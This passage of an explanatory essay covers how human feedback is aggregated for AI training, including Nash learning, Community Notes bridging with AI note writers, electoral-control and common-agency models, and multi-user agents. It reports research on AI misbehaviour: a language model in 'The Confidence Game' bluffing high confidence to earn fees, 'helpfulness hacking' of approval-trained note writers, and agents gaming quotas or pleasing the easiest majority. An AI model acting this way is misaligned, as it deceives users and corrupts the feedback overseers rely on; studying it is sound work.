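Two well-known rules always pick the Condorcet winner if there is one. The Copeland rule ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. The Kemeny rule chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual comparisons. According to Halpern and colleagues, some developers already use the Copeland rule implicitly by replacing the labels for each pair of answers with the majority's choice before training.

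*Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) proposes training losses meant to follow the Copeland and Kemeny rules while still working with ordinary gradient-based training. It proves that the Copeland loss favours the majority's choice on a single pair of answers. This result alone does not show that the loss follows the Copeland rule across many pairs, because the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss also favours the majority's choice on a single pair but produces a Borda ranking when it combines many. The experiments use only synthetic data.

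Majority rules ignore how strongly people prefer one option to another. They choose A over C even though this gives each of the sixty 0.2 more and each of the forty 0.8 less. Majority rules also depend on turnout as much as the Borda count does, because B wins every majority contest once the forty rate more than one and a half times as often as the sixty.

Sometimes no Condorcet winner exists. If three equally large groups rank three answers ABC, BCA and CAB, then two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. A reward model can't represent this cycle, because it gives each answer one score, and if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A must also score higher than C.

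### Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback can handle such cycles because it doesn't use scores. It learns the probability that people prefer one answer to another, and treats training as a game between two policies. Each policy produces an answer, and the policy whose answer people prefer wins. Training looks for a policy π that does as well as possible against its toughest opponent:

π* = arg max_π min_π′ P(π preferred to π′).

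The solution is a Nash equilibrium of this game, and no other policy can beat it more than half the time. In the three-way cycle, the solution gives each answer a third of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors. In the spreadsheet example, it always gives A, because A beats both alternatives. Real language models have too many possible answers to list, so developers approximate the solution by having the policy compete against versions of itself.

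Gölz and colleagues proved that Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion any method can guarantee, regardless of which answers raters compare or how closely the policy must stay to the reference model. This is a strong argument for using Nash learning when a developer knows little about the raters.

But a method with a better worst-case guarantee can still give a worse result in some cases. Suppose each of the sixty picks A over C 85% of the time, and everyone's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. A then beats C by 51% to 49%, so Nash learning always gives A, which has an average value of 0.6. An ordinary reward model takes account of the size of each win, and C beats B by a wider margin than A does, so the model ranks C first. C is the better result here, with an average value of 0.8.

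In *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) apply the same game to a different question: which of several agents works best for a particular task or user group. Their method returns a set of winners when disagreement among raters leaves no single best agent.

### Separate models for different groups

If the assistant in the spreadsheet example could tell the two groups apart, it could give A to the sixty and B to the forty. Everyone would then get an answer worth 1.0, which no shared answer can match.

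One person rarely gives enough feedback to train a separate reward model, as Cobot's researchers found with most of its users. Developers can instead group people with similar ratings and fit a reward model to each group. Another approach, which Halpern and colleagues also describe, treats each person's taste as a mixture of a few shared components, such as a preference for brevity or for examples. Developers can then estimate a person's mixture from a handful of ratings.

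People also belong to several groups at once. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method for this, called GLHF, that keeps a separate set of answer probabilities for each group. When someone arrives, the agent mixes the probabilities for all the groups that person belongs to, and their next comparison updates the probabilities for each of those groups. With enough data, each group gets the same worst-case guarantee that Nash learning gives only to the population as a whole. If nearly all of a group's members share a favourite answer, and the agent is free to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

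The researchers tested GLHF on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They turned each training respondent's ratings into a single comparison and measured welfare using held-out respondents' ratings. One of the six overlapping groups contained everyone, and others were based on characteristics such as age, coffee expertise and working from home.

| Method | Average distortion for the worst-off group |
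|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 |
| Serving all four coffees equally often, with no training | 1.12 |
| GLHF with everyone in one group | 1.25 |
| Nash learning for everyone | 1.28 |

Training on everyone's comparisons raised average welfare but served the worst-off group less well than no training would have. This is the study's most useful finding for anyone who runs a shared agent, because a rising average could hide the harm to that group. The size of GLHF's advantage is less certain. The researchers chose the groups using a reserved part of the data and deliberately included some with unusual preferences, which favours a method that can treat groups differently. GLHF also did better in a second test, on six answers to why the sky is blue, but a language model simulated the raters in that test.

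Serving small groups well still takes a lot of data. The error in GLHF's guarantee shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of raters in the group, so a group that makes up 1% of users needs about 100 times as many raters overall to get the precision that the whole population gets. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) presents a method for using limited data more efficiently when training reward models for particular countries. It starts from a global reward model and drops the comparisons on which the country's raters agree with that model, since these add little. It then gives less weight to the comparisons on which they disagree with it most strongly, to avoid making the new model too biased. However, these may be the cases where people in that country most need their own model.

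Separate models also can't settle every conflict. A team split between London and San Francisco still needs one meeting time, however well the agent knows each person's preferences. Even where separate answers are possible, Halpern and colleagues note that personalisation risks narrowing the information people see and reinforcing what they already believe. Lessons don't harm the forty who want them, but flattering or one-sided answers might harm a user who prefers them.

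Few of these alternatives had become standard by 2026. In March of that year, Rawat described some of the work on protecting the worst-off, Nash learning and personalisation as "preprint-level rather than settled practice". The later work described here adds theorems and experiments on existing or simulated ratings, so it is unclear how well any of these rules would work in a live loop, where people unhappy with the result may stop rating or leave.

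## Rewarding what opposed groups both approve

Another way to combine ratings is to reward only what people on opposite sides both approve of, which researchers call bridging. The best-known example is Community Notes, the system that X (formerly Twitter) uses to add context to misleading posts. Volunteers write short notes and rate one another's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X displays a note under the post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Since September 2025, AI systems have also written notes, and developers can use the ratings to improve these systems, so Community Notes is now a large live test of bridging as a way to steer AI.

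### Separating helpfulness from leaning

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the original algorithm, which carries the system's first name. A helpful rating counts as 1, a somewhat helpful one as 0.5 and an unhelpful one as 0. The algorithm predicts the rating that user *u* will give note *n* as

r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ.

- μ is the overall mean, which reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
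- iᵤ is the rater's leniency.
- iₙ is the note's general helpfulness.
- fᵤ and fₙ are the leanings of the rater and the note, each a positive or negative number. If both lean the same way, their product is positive and the predicted rating goes up. If they lean opposite ways, it goes down.

The algorithm isn't given anyone's politics. It adjusts all these numbers until its predictions match the recorded ratings as closely as possible, so people who rate notes alike end up with similar leanings. In practice, these leanings largely match the left-right divide.

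Only a note's general helpfulness, iₙ, counts towards display, and it has to reach 0.40. The current version, described in *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), also requires the note's leaning to be between −0.5 and 0.5 and applies several further checks.

Suppose 80 raters have a leaning of +1 and 20 have a leaning of −1. The overall mean is 0.2 and everyone's leniency is 0. The larger group loves note A and the smaller group rejects it, while both groups moderately like note B.

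| | Average rating from the 80 | Average rating from the 20 | Overall average | General helpfulness | Leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 1.0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Note B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 |

To fit the ratings of A, the algorithm needs 0.2 + iₙ + fₙ = 1 for the larger group and 0.2 + iₙ − fₙ = 0 for the smaller one, so iₙ = 0.3 and fₙ = 0.5. For B, a general helpfulness of 0.5 with no leaning explains both groups' ratings. X would therefore display B, even though A has the higher average rating.

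If 800 more people joined the larger group and loved A, A's average rating would rise to 0.98, but its general helpfulness would stay at 0.3. Averaging and the Borda count, by contrast, let a group win by rating more often.

The example leaves out a penalty on large numbers, which is five times as heavy for general helpfulness as for leanings. If only the 80 have rated A, their ratings imply that iₙ + fₙ should be about 0.8 but don't determine how to divide it. The split with the smallest penalty gives about 0.13 to general helpfulness and 0.67 to leaning. One side's approval therefore counts mostly as leaning until the other side has rated the note.

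Wojcik and colleagues compared this algorithm with the pilot's earlier rule, which selected notes that at least 84% of raters called helpful. In a survey of Twitter users, notes chosen by the new algorithm made people 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post, compared with 22% for the old rule. Democrats found the new selection about 3 percentage points more helpful, and Republicans about 10 points. The 41% is probably an overestimate, because the team used the same survey to choose among several algorithms. In a later survey with a looser cutoff for notes, the effect was 26%, and there was no significant difference between the parties.

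### Training AI on cross-group approval

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, propose to use this score to train AI note writers. They call the method reinforcement learning from community feedback. It would work as follows:

1. A language model drafts a note.
2. A reward model predicts how several different types of rater would rate it.
3. The system calculates the general helpfulness that the note would get from those ratings.
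4. Training uses that figure as the reward.

This reward model would push the writer towards notes like B, while one that predicted the average rating would push it towards notes like A. Only humans would rate the notes the AI submitted, so humans would still decide which ones X displays.

The closest system to this in use is the Community Writer, built by X's Community Notes team. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) explain that the system drafts notes with two versions of the Grok language model, one of which was trained further on what people previously found helpful. They describe this training only in general terms, so it is unclear how closely the 2025 proposal was followed.

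Feedback also steers the Community Writer without changing its weights. Before submitting a note, it compares the draft with its 100 most recent successes and 100 most recent failures. After submission, it checks the ratings every minute and deletes notes that seem unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings.

### Admission and quotas

X admitted the first AI writer on 2 September 2025. Anyone can build one, but it has to pass automatic checks on 50 notes before volunteers see its work. At least 95% of the notes must have working links, at least 98% must pass a test for abuse, and enough of them must score well on a model that predicts whether raters will find a note relevant and free of opinion.

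X then sets a daily quota based on the writer's hit rate:

hit rate = (notes displayed − notes rejected) / all notes.

The calculation leaves out notes with fewer than ten ratings and no verdict. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. Miller and colleagues explain that the quota protects volunteers' time by forcing large AI writers to do better than the average human.

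The quota also acts as a scoring rule, and it gives writers an incentive to avoid hard cases. A new note raises a writer's hit rate only if its chance of being displayed, minus its chance of being rejected, is higher than the writer's current rate. A writer with a 20% hit rate would therefore lower it by writing about a subject where only 7% of notes succeed, even if those notes were badly needed.

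### How well the AI notes do

AI writers quickly became a large part of the system. Early on, eight AI accounts wrote 5–10% of the notes the public saw each day, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of them, Indicator reported.

Three studies compare AI notes with human ones. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers all notes from September 2025 to March 2026. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers an overlapping period, from February to early May 2026. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built their own AI writer and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts.

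| Study | What it compares | AI notes displayed | Human notes displayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute | All notes | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| De and colleagues | All notes | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| Li and Bakker | Notes on the same posts | 13.1% | 18.0% |

The first two comparisons favour AI partly because AI and human writers choose different posts. The third avoids most of this problem but puts AI at a disadvantage. AI writers could start only after enough users had flagged a post, and by then a human had often written a note. The typical AI note got 22 ratings, while the typical human note got 51. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. This is the fairest of the three comparisons, and it suggests that AI has a real but modest advantage.

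The Community Writer's results for June 2026 support the same conclusion. It wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed notes, while using only 22% of ratings. Its notes were therefore about 1.6 times as likely to be displayed as other notes. Miller and colleagues also report that the total number of human and AI notes displayed each day has risen by 86% since AI writers arrived. Of the posts with a displayed note, 42% had no note proposed by a human. AI has probably added many notes that nobody would otherwise have written, although some people may not have written one because an AI note was already there.

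### True notes that one side rejects

Bridging works well where there is common ground. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, sorted notes by topic and found that X displayed 27.2% of notes about scams and fraud, which both left and right dislike, but 6.7% of notes about immigration and 7.4% of notes about elections.

The formula doesn't measure truth, so it can't distinguish a true note that one side resents from propaganda. If one side accepts an accurate note and the other rejects it, the note gets the same numbers as note A, and readers see the misleading post without a correction. The topic figures don't prove that this happens often, because notes on immigration may also be worse than notes on other topics.

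One reply is that many notes fail because of how people write them. The R Street Institute found that X displayed 15.8% of AI notes on politics, compared with 5.7% of human ones. Raters were also less likely to call AI notes biased or speculative. This suggests that a neutral writer can get more corrections displayed on divisive subjects, though AI writers may also have picked easier political posts. Another reply is that a correction has little value if the people it is meant for don't trust it. The survey by Wojcik and colleagues gives this some support, since the selected notes had similar effects on people in both parties.

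The opposite error is a false note that both sides find convincing. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Allen and colleagues that found 97% of notes on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. This result is reassuring about human writers, but it predates AI writers trained to win approval. Li and colleagues warn that such training could produce "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write polished, well-sourced notes that are wrong. Requiring approval from both sides won't help if raters can't detect the errors.

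### Waiting for enough ratings

Bridging is also slow, and few notes get through. Laprevotte reports that X displays about 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the post appeared, when most of the people who will ever see the post have already seen it. Meta, which adopted a similar system, displayed 6%.

The penalty on general helpfulness explains much of the delay. It has roughly the effect of adding nine neutral ratings to every note. With *k* real ratings,

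iₙ ≈ *r* × *k* / (*k* + 9),

where *r* is how far the ratings exceed, on average, what the overall mean, leniency and leaning would predict. If *r* is 0.6, the note needs 18 ratings to reach 0.40. If *r* is 0.5, it needs 36. Among 529,847 undisplayed notes that had passed the other main checks, Laprevotte found that about a third would qualify if they got enough further ratings of the same quality. Many never will, because raters move on. Of the older notes in this group, 44% got no more ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

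The penalty can also cause a favourable rating to lower a note's score. Suppose a note's score is exactly at the threshold of 0.40, and a lenient rater gives the note a 1. If the model's prediction for that rater was 0.7 before counting the note's own helpfulness, the rating is only 0.3 higher. Because 0.3 is less than 0.40, the rating lowers the note's score and X doesn't display the note.

The argument for keeping the penalty is that it stops a few lucky or coordinated ratings from putting a bad note in front of millions of people. Laprevotte proposes a faster rule that displays a note if its evidence is at least as strong as that behind several earlier displayed notes. The rule compares support, opposition and the number of raters on each side, and a further favourable rating can never count against a note. In a replay of 857,256 notes, the rule selected 75% of the notes that X had displayed,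 typically about an hour sooner, and added 35,945 others. A sample of raters judged the additions about as good as the notes that only X's rule had selected. The extra notes are the stronger argument for the change, because an hour is a small gain when the average delay is 26 hours. A replay can't show how writers and raters would respond to the new rule.

Revising notes in response to feedback makes the shortage of ratings worse. In February 2026 X introduced Collaborative Notes, which Grok drafts and then rewrites using contributors' suggestions. De and colleagues found that rewriting made the notes more helpful, but that only 41% of the people who rated a first version came back to rate the second. Each version needs its own ratings because it counts as a new note. X displayed 1.8% of these notes, far below the rates for ordinary AI and human notes.

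### Does the rule reward blandness?

A writer that needs both sides' approval has reason to avoid anything that might annoy either. Li and colleagues expect simple training on the score to produce a single "optimally inoffensive" style. They suggest also rewarding notes that try new styles or lines of research, though somebody would then have to decide how much approval to give up for novelty.

The field test by Li and Bakker shows some signs of this. Centrist raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones on a scale from 0 to 1, but the advantage shrank towards the extremes. On the fitted curve, it reached zero at a leaning of about +0.55 on the right and −1 on the left. Yet critical raters complained of missing key points about equally often for AI notes (38%) and human notes (39%), so the AI's neutral tone doesn't seem to have come from leaving out awkward facts. They complained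 more often about AI notes (37%) than human ones (26%) that the post needed no note, often because it was a joke or an opinion.

This is weak evidence about training, because Li and Bakker instructed existing language models to write the notes and didn't train them on ratings. A model trained through thousands of rounds of reward for cross-group approval might be much blander.

### Which division counts?

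The rule rewards agreement only across the division its formula can represent. X gives each rater one leaning, so it can place people on a line from left to right, but it can't also record whether people on either side trust public institutions.

Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one leaning per rater is enough by fitting the model to 212.9 million ratings with two. They interpret the second leaning as trust in institutions, because it mattered most for notes about COVID-19 and Ukraine. On ratings held out from training, adding the second leaning cut the typical prediction error from 0.309 to 0.290, while adding a third made almost no difference.

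The second division is closely linked to which notes the public sees. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided left from right, X displayed 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement over institutions, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. Adding a second leaning wouldn't by itself get more of the notes that caused the most disagreement displayed, because their general helpfulness is low in both versions of the model. The designers would also have to decide whether a note needs approval across both divisions, which is stricter than the present rule, or across either one, which is more lenient.

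Wojcik and colleagues started with one leaning because they had little data and a second barely improved predictions. They expected to add more leanings as the number of contributors grew, but X still used only one in 2026.

The division the algorithm finds also depends on who rates. Andreou and Sirivianos report that a small minority of raters submit most of the ratings, and warn that this minority may shape the leanings for everyone. In the example of notes A and B, the larger group couldn't win by adding more ratings. But very active raters could still influence which disagreement the algorithm treats as the main one, and therefore whose agreement a note needs.

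## Common and conflicting interests among raters

A rule such as bridging determines whose approval an agent needs, but the agent can still do very little for those people. Voters have this problem with politicians. They can't watch most of what a politician does, campaign promises aren't binding, and voters can only respond at the end of the term, by keeping the politician or choosing another. That choice gives voters real control when they all want the same thing, but their control can collapse when each wants a separate share of the benefits.

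### Judging an agent by its results

In the model that Ferejohn (1986) set out in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, the voter ignores promises and looks only at results. Each term goes as follows:

1. The incumbent learns how favourable conditions are. This is a number θ, which the voter never sees.
2. The incumbent chooses an amount of effort *a*, which the voter can't see either.
3. The voter sees the result, *a* × θ, and reappoints the incumbent if it reaches a threshold *K*. Otherwise an identical challenger takes over.

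A poor result can therefore come from laziness or from bad luck, and the voter can't tell which.

Suppose that θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, that keeping the job is worth 10 hours of effort to the incumbent, and that the threshold is 5. If θ is 0.8, the incumbent needs 6.25 hours to reach the threshold and works exactly that long, since extra effort brings no benefit. If θ is 0.4, reaching it would take 12.5 hours, which is more than the job is worth, so the incumbent does no work and loses the job.

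In general, if keeping the job is worth *D* hours, the incumbent makes the effort only when *K*/θ is at most *D*. This happens with probability 1 − *K*/*D*, so the average result is

*K* × (1 − *K*/*D*).

When *D* is 10, a threshold of 1 gives an average result of 0.9, because the incumbent nearly always meets it but does little. A threshold of 9 gives the same average, because the incumbent gives up nine times out of ten. The best threshold is 5, which the incumbent meets half the time, for an average of 2.5.

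The voter's threat is credible because the voter loses nothing by following the rule. The incumbent's effort is over by election day, and the challenger is no better or worse than the incumbent. All of the voter's power comes from the incumbent's wish to stay in office. If keeping the job were worth only 2 hours, the best threshold would be 1 and the average result would be 0.5.

Ferejohn concluded that the voter should use the same threshold every term. Gieczewski and Li (2024), in a comment also called *Incumbent Performance and Electoral Control*, found a mistake in his calculation. He left out the fact that a harsh threshold next term makes the job less worth keeping now, which reduces the incumbent's effort in every earlier term. The voter does better by starting strict and becoming more lenient.

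For example, suppose each term in office is worth 10 hours of effort, the incumbent values the next term at 90% of this one, and a dismissed incumbent can never return. Ferejohn's method gives a constant threshold of about 5.2. The corrected thresholds start at about 5.9, fall to 4.7 in the second term and approach 4.0. The chance of reappointment rises from 50% in the first term towards 68%. In this case the voter gains only about 6% in total from the correction, but the advice is quite different, because the voter should become more lenient each term, not tougher.

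### Three raters who each want a share

So far we have assumed a single voter, or many with identical interests. Ferejohn then considered voters who each care only about what they receive. The incumbent divides the benefits and needs a majority's approval.

Suppose Dana, Eli and Farah share an agent, and their company will keep it only if at least two of them approve. Each demands three hours of the agent's work in return for approval. The agent needs only two approvals, so it spends six hours satisfying Dana and Eli and ignores Farah. She would be better off asking for two hours, because the agent would then choose her over Dana or Eli. Whoever it then leaves out can lower their own demand in the same way.

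| Latest change | Dana's demand | Eli's demand | Farah's demand | Whom the agent serves | Hours worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 3 | Dana and Eli | 6 |
| Farah asks for less | 3 | 3 | 2 | Dana and Farah | 5 |
| Eli asks for less | 3 | 1 | 2 | Eli and Farah | 3 |
| Dana asks for less | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | Dana and Eli | 1.5 |
| Farah asks for less | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | Dana and Farah | 0.75 |

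Each change makes sense for the person who makes it, since 15 minutes is better than nothing. But together the three have cut the agent's work from six hours to 45 minutes, and the undercutting can continue. Ferejohn proved that the only equilibrium is for everyone to demand nothing and the incumbent to do nothing. If Dana alone went back to demanding three hours, the agent would rely on the other two. Replacing the agent wouldn't help either, because its successor would face the same three people and could play them off against each other.

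This works only if the agent can leave somebody out. If all three want it to fix the same bug, three hours of work satisfies everyone, and nobody can gain by asking for less. Raters with common interests can therefore act like Ferejohn's single voter.

### Three ways to stop the undercutting

Ferejohn showed that if voters all judge the incumbent by the total result instead of their own share, they regain the full control a single voter would have. In the earlier example, Dana, Eli and Farah would then keep the agent only if its results for all three added up to at least 5, so Farah could no longer attract the agent by asking for less.

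The standard doesn't depend on who gets the benefits, so the agent could meet it by working only for Dana. The three also have to agree on how to measure the total benefit, and Ferejohn notes that politicians will try to tempt groups of voters away from any such agreement. Users of an AI agent usually see only their own conversations, so someone else, probably the developer, would have to measure the total for them.

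If the agent needs approval from all three raters, it can't leave anyone out, but each rater now has a reason to demand too much. Suppose again that keeping the job is worth 10 hours and that luck varies from 0 to 1. If each rater chooses the demand that is best for them given what the others demand, each demands 2.5. The agent then needs a total of 7.5 and gives up three times out of four. The average total result is about 1.9, compared with 2.5 under the shared standard.

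The loss arises because a rater who asks for more keeps all the extra benefit, while all three bear the greater risk that the agent will give up. The loss grows with more raters. By the same calculation, an agent with 99 raters gives up 99% of the time.

**Reward for total benefit.** The developer could also drop the pass mark and reward the agent for every useful hour, whoever receives it. Farah then gains nothing by asking for less, because the agent no longer needs a majority. But the agent will tend to work for whoever is easiest to help. If an hour produces twice as much benefit for Dana as for Farah, Dana may get all of the agent's time.

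### Several principals paying one agent

Voters can only keep or dismiss an incumbent, but employers and customers can also pay for what they want. Economists call it "common agency" when several principals (the people an agent acts for) try to influence the same agent. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) gives the example of a brand manager who answers to both the marketing and the financial vice-president. In the paper's model, each principal separately announces a payment for each possible outcome. The agent adds up the offers and chooses an action that the principals cannot observe.

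Bernheim and Whinston proved that the principals' combined offers are always the cheapest way to obtain the action they get, but that action may be the wrong one. To make an agent work harder, principals usually have to tie its pay more closely to results, and an agent that dislikes risk needs extra pay to accept this. Under certain conditions, principals who act separately then obtain too little effort.

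Principals acting separately may buy less effort than they would together, because each of the *J* principals weighs only 1/*J* of the total gain against the full extra cost. Suppose more effort would bring ten principals a total gain of 100 and cost 40 more in pay. They would buy it if they acted together, but separately each compares a gain of 10 with a cost of 40 and doesn't. If the agent is indifferent to risk, the problem disappears, and separate offers can produce the same action as a joint one.

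One remedy is an intermediary who collects all the offers and is the only one allowed to deal with the agent. A developer who pools ratings and trains an agent has a similar role, since users can't adjust the agent's policy directly. The intermediary in the model earns only what the principals offer, so it has a reason to choose the action that is best for them jointly. A developer, however, may also earn money from advertisers, or from users who stay longer than is good for them.

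*Contracts with Cooperating Principals*, a 2026 paper on contract theory, attributes the rivalry between principals in common agency to the rule that the agent must take a single action for all of them. A deployed agent with one policy for everyone has the same constraint. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about the usual reward model, which has a single objective.

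*Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) applies the theory to language models. It treats each objective as a principal trying to influence the model, and proves that competition among the principals leads to exactly one policy. This makes the model's behaviour predictable, but the user still has to set the weight of each objective before the game begins.

### Teaching an agent that serves several people

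People who rate a chatbot are usually closer to teachers than to clients who pay for particular outcomes. In an assistance game, a robot tries to maximise a person's payoff but has to work out what that payoff is from the person's behaviour. A single person has an incentive to teach the robot accurately, because they share the same goal. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends this to a robot that serves several people and tries to maximise the sum of their payoffs. Each person still cares only about their own payoff, so they no longer share a goal with the robot.

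The robot can choose badly even if everyone is honest. In one version of the game, the robot watches people choose repeatedly among several options, then picks one option permanently. If it watches one person who always chooses well, it learns all it needs. If it watches several people, it may pick an inferior option, which lowers welfare in every later round, because their choices show only each person's favourite. In the earlier spreadsheet example, nobody would choose the formula with a short explanation, even though it had the highest average value.

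People may also gain by misreporting their preferences. A theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard implies that this is possible under almost any rule that allows more than two outcomes and doesn't let one person decide. Fickinger and colleagues propose reducing the incentive to do so by learning from choices that affect the person who makes them.

Suppose you and two other people vote on options X, Y and Z, with ties broken at random. You value the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and one of the others has voted for Y and the other for Z. An honest vote for X makes a three-way tie, which is worth 0.33 to you on average. A vote for Y makes Y win, which is worth 0.4, so you do better by pretending to prefer Y. Suppose you also have to live with the option you voted for during a trial period that matters to you as much as the final outcome. Honesty then gives you 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 and pretending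 gives you 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so you do better by being honest.

In a second paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) calculated that a person can gain by pretending for one third of possible preferences without this change, and for one ninth with it. This is a good argument for implicit ratings based on real choices. A false thumbs-down has no downside for a programmer, but keeping bad code just to influence training means having to work with it.

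### Leaving the rating to others

All these models assume that people will rate the agent. A rating takes time, and most of the benefit goes to others. Suppose it takes 5 seconds to explain what was wrong with an answer, and the explanation improves the agent enough to save each of 100,000 users a thousandth of a second. The users save 100 seconds in total, but the rater spends 5 seconds and saves only 0.001. A self-interested user would leave the work to somebody else, and if everybody does this, the agent never improves.

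Economists call it free-riding when people use others' ratings without contributing their own. Avery, Resnick and Zeckhauser explain in *The Market for Evaluations* (1999) that an evaluation is a public good, because one person can use it without leaving less for others, and that people supply too few public goods when supplying them is voluntary. Users may also wait for others to try something first. When a new version of an agent is released, the first users encounter its faults, and their complaints benefit later users.

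Common interests make free-riding more tempting. If other people want exactly what you want, their ratings train the agent as well as yours would. You have a stronger reason to rate when they want something different, because their ratings may make the agent worse for you. The agent may therefore get too few ratings from people who broadly agree and more from those who feel that other people's ratings are making it worse.

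People rarely give ratings. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), 372 software developers used a coding assistant for nine weeks and rated only about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. In *Feedback by Design* (2026), some users said they stopped giving feedback if the AI got basic things wrong more than twice, and that it was hard to explain why an answer was wrong. These reasons suggest that free-riding is only part of the explanation. People may also stay silent because rating is difficult or they doubt it has any effect.

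Avery and colleagues propose paying early evaluators with money from those who benefit later. Ideally, such a scheme would balance its budget, charge everyone the same price for the same action, and be voluntary, but they proved that it can guarantee any two of these and not all three. Their payments don't depend on what evaluators report, which removes a reason to lie but gives no reason to take care. Paying people whose ratings match those of others would encourage effort but, as they point out, discourage unusual opinions. If an agent's users really disagree, this could hide the disagreement from the developer.

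### Is a trained agent like a politician?

The incumbent in Ferejohn's model wants to keep the job, works out what each voter will accept, and plans ahead. An AI agent may do none of this. The policy-gradient rule makes well-rated actions more likely, so the agent can learn from ratings without knowing they exist.

Some of Ferejohn's results hold even if the agent doesn't plan. Suppose training gives a reward of 1 whenever at least two of three raters approve, minus a small penalty for each hour of work. Trial and error will lead the agent to the two raters who are easiest to satisfy, just as calculation led the incumbent to the majority that demanded the least. The undercutting is less likely to follow, because the rater left out would have to realise what was happening and ask for less, and most users of a chatbot know nothing about each other's standards.

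Developers more often count each person's rating separately and add them up, which is closer to rewarding total benefit. Farah's thumbs-down then still counts even when the other two approve. Satisfying only the easiest majority is a more serious problem when a developer replaces individual ratings with the majority's choice before training.

A moderate threshold is also useful in training, though for a different reason. If the standard is so high that every attempt fails, or so low that every attempt passes, the scores are all the same and don't indicate which behaviour to encourage. The variance of the scores is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the pass rate, so it is highest when half the attempts pass. But Gieczewski and Li's advice to become more lenient has no basis if the agent doesn't look ahead, because it works only through the incumbent's expectations.

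Choosing which model to keep looks more like an election. A developer compares a new version with the current one to decide whether to release it, or withdraws a version that has gone wrong. But Ferejohn assumes that all politicians are identical, so dismissing one can only motivate the next. Because AI models differ, a developer gains by keeping the better one even if neither model has information that it could be replaced.

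Selection also has the same weakness as majority rule. If a developer releases whichever version most users prefer, a version that neglects a third of them can win every time. This can happen without any strategy on the model's part, and users whose preferred version always loses have little control over what the developer releases next.

### Agents that try to be hired again

A language model can plan ahead if its instructions give it a reason to. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti studied an agent that earns a fee whenever a user gives it a task, whether or not it succeeds. The agent knows its chance of success and reports either high or low confidence. The user then hands over the task or does it herself. If she does it herself, she never learns whether the agent would have succeeded. She has to judge the agent's honesty and ability from its reports and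 the results she sees.

Complete honesty is provably not an equilibrium in the two-round game. If the user believed that the agent always told the truth, she would blame a failure on bad luck. The agent could therefore claim high confidence on a hard task, collect the fee and keep its reputation. Ferejohn's model has the same difficulty, because the voter can't distinguish bad luck from bad behaviour.

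The researchers then put a language model in the agent's position and told it its true chance of success. Across 100 combinations of the user's beliefs and the weight on future fees, it reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail and 98% of the tasks it would probably complete, so the reports still carried some information. Where theory predicted that it would always bluff, it bluffed 72% of the time. It seems to have been too pessimistic about the user, since it estimated her chance of accepting a high report at only 68% on average when she was certain to accept.

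The model also had to estimate its chances of answering real mathematics questions correctly. Asked directly, it reported an average confidence of 82% and got 73% right. Inside the game, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 10 percentage points to 19. Answers given with at least 90% confidence were right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% inside it.

Arghal and colleagues calculated that a user who trusted the bluffing model would lose 68% of what she could have gained from an honest agent. A user who knew exactly how often the model bluffed could recover less than a third of this loss, because the reports no longer contain the information she would need to recover the rest.

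These results show that a current model can respond to the prospect of being hired again. They don't show how often this happens in normal use, because the experiment rewarded the model for collecting fees and used a simulated user who followed a fixed rule. Still, the incentive is realistic for any agent whose developer earns money when people use it. The study also suggests that users have less control when the agent can influence which of its results they see.

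### One shared agent or one each?

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared two arrangements in 77 scenarios where users had to share something scarce. Either a single agent coordinated for all the users, or each user had a separate agent that could message the others. Separate agents may seem safer if a shared agent can play its users off against each other. In some scenarios, researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In others, programmers shared a queue for getting code into a release, patients needed urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, or friends placed a joint order or booking.

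The coordinator usually did better. The table gives results for two Claude models. The budget and release queue figures are percentages of the best possible value. The clinic figures are the percentage of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient permanently losing theirs.

| What users shared | Model | One coordinator | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
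| Computing budget | Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
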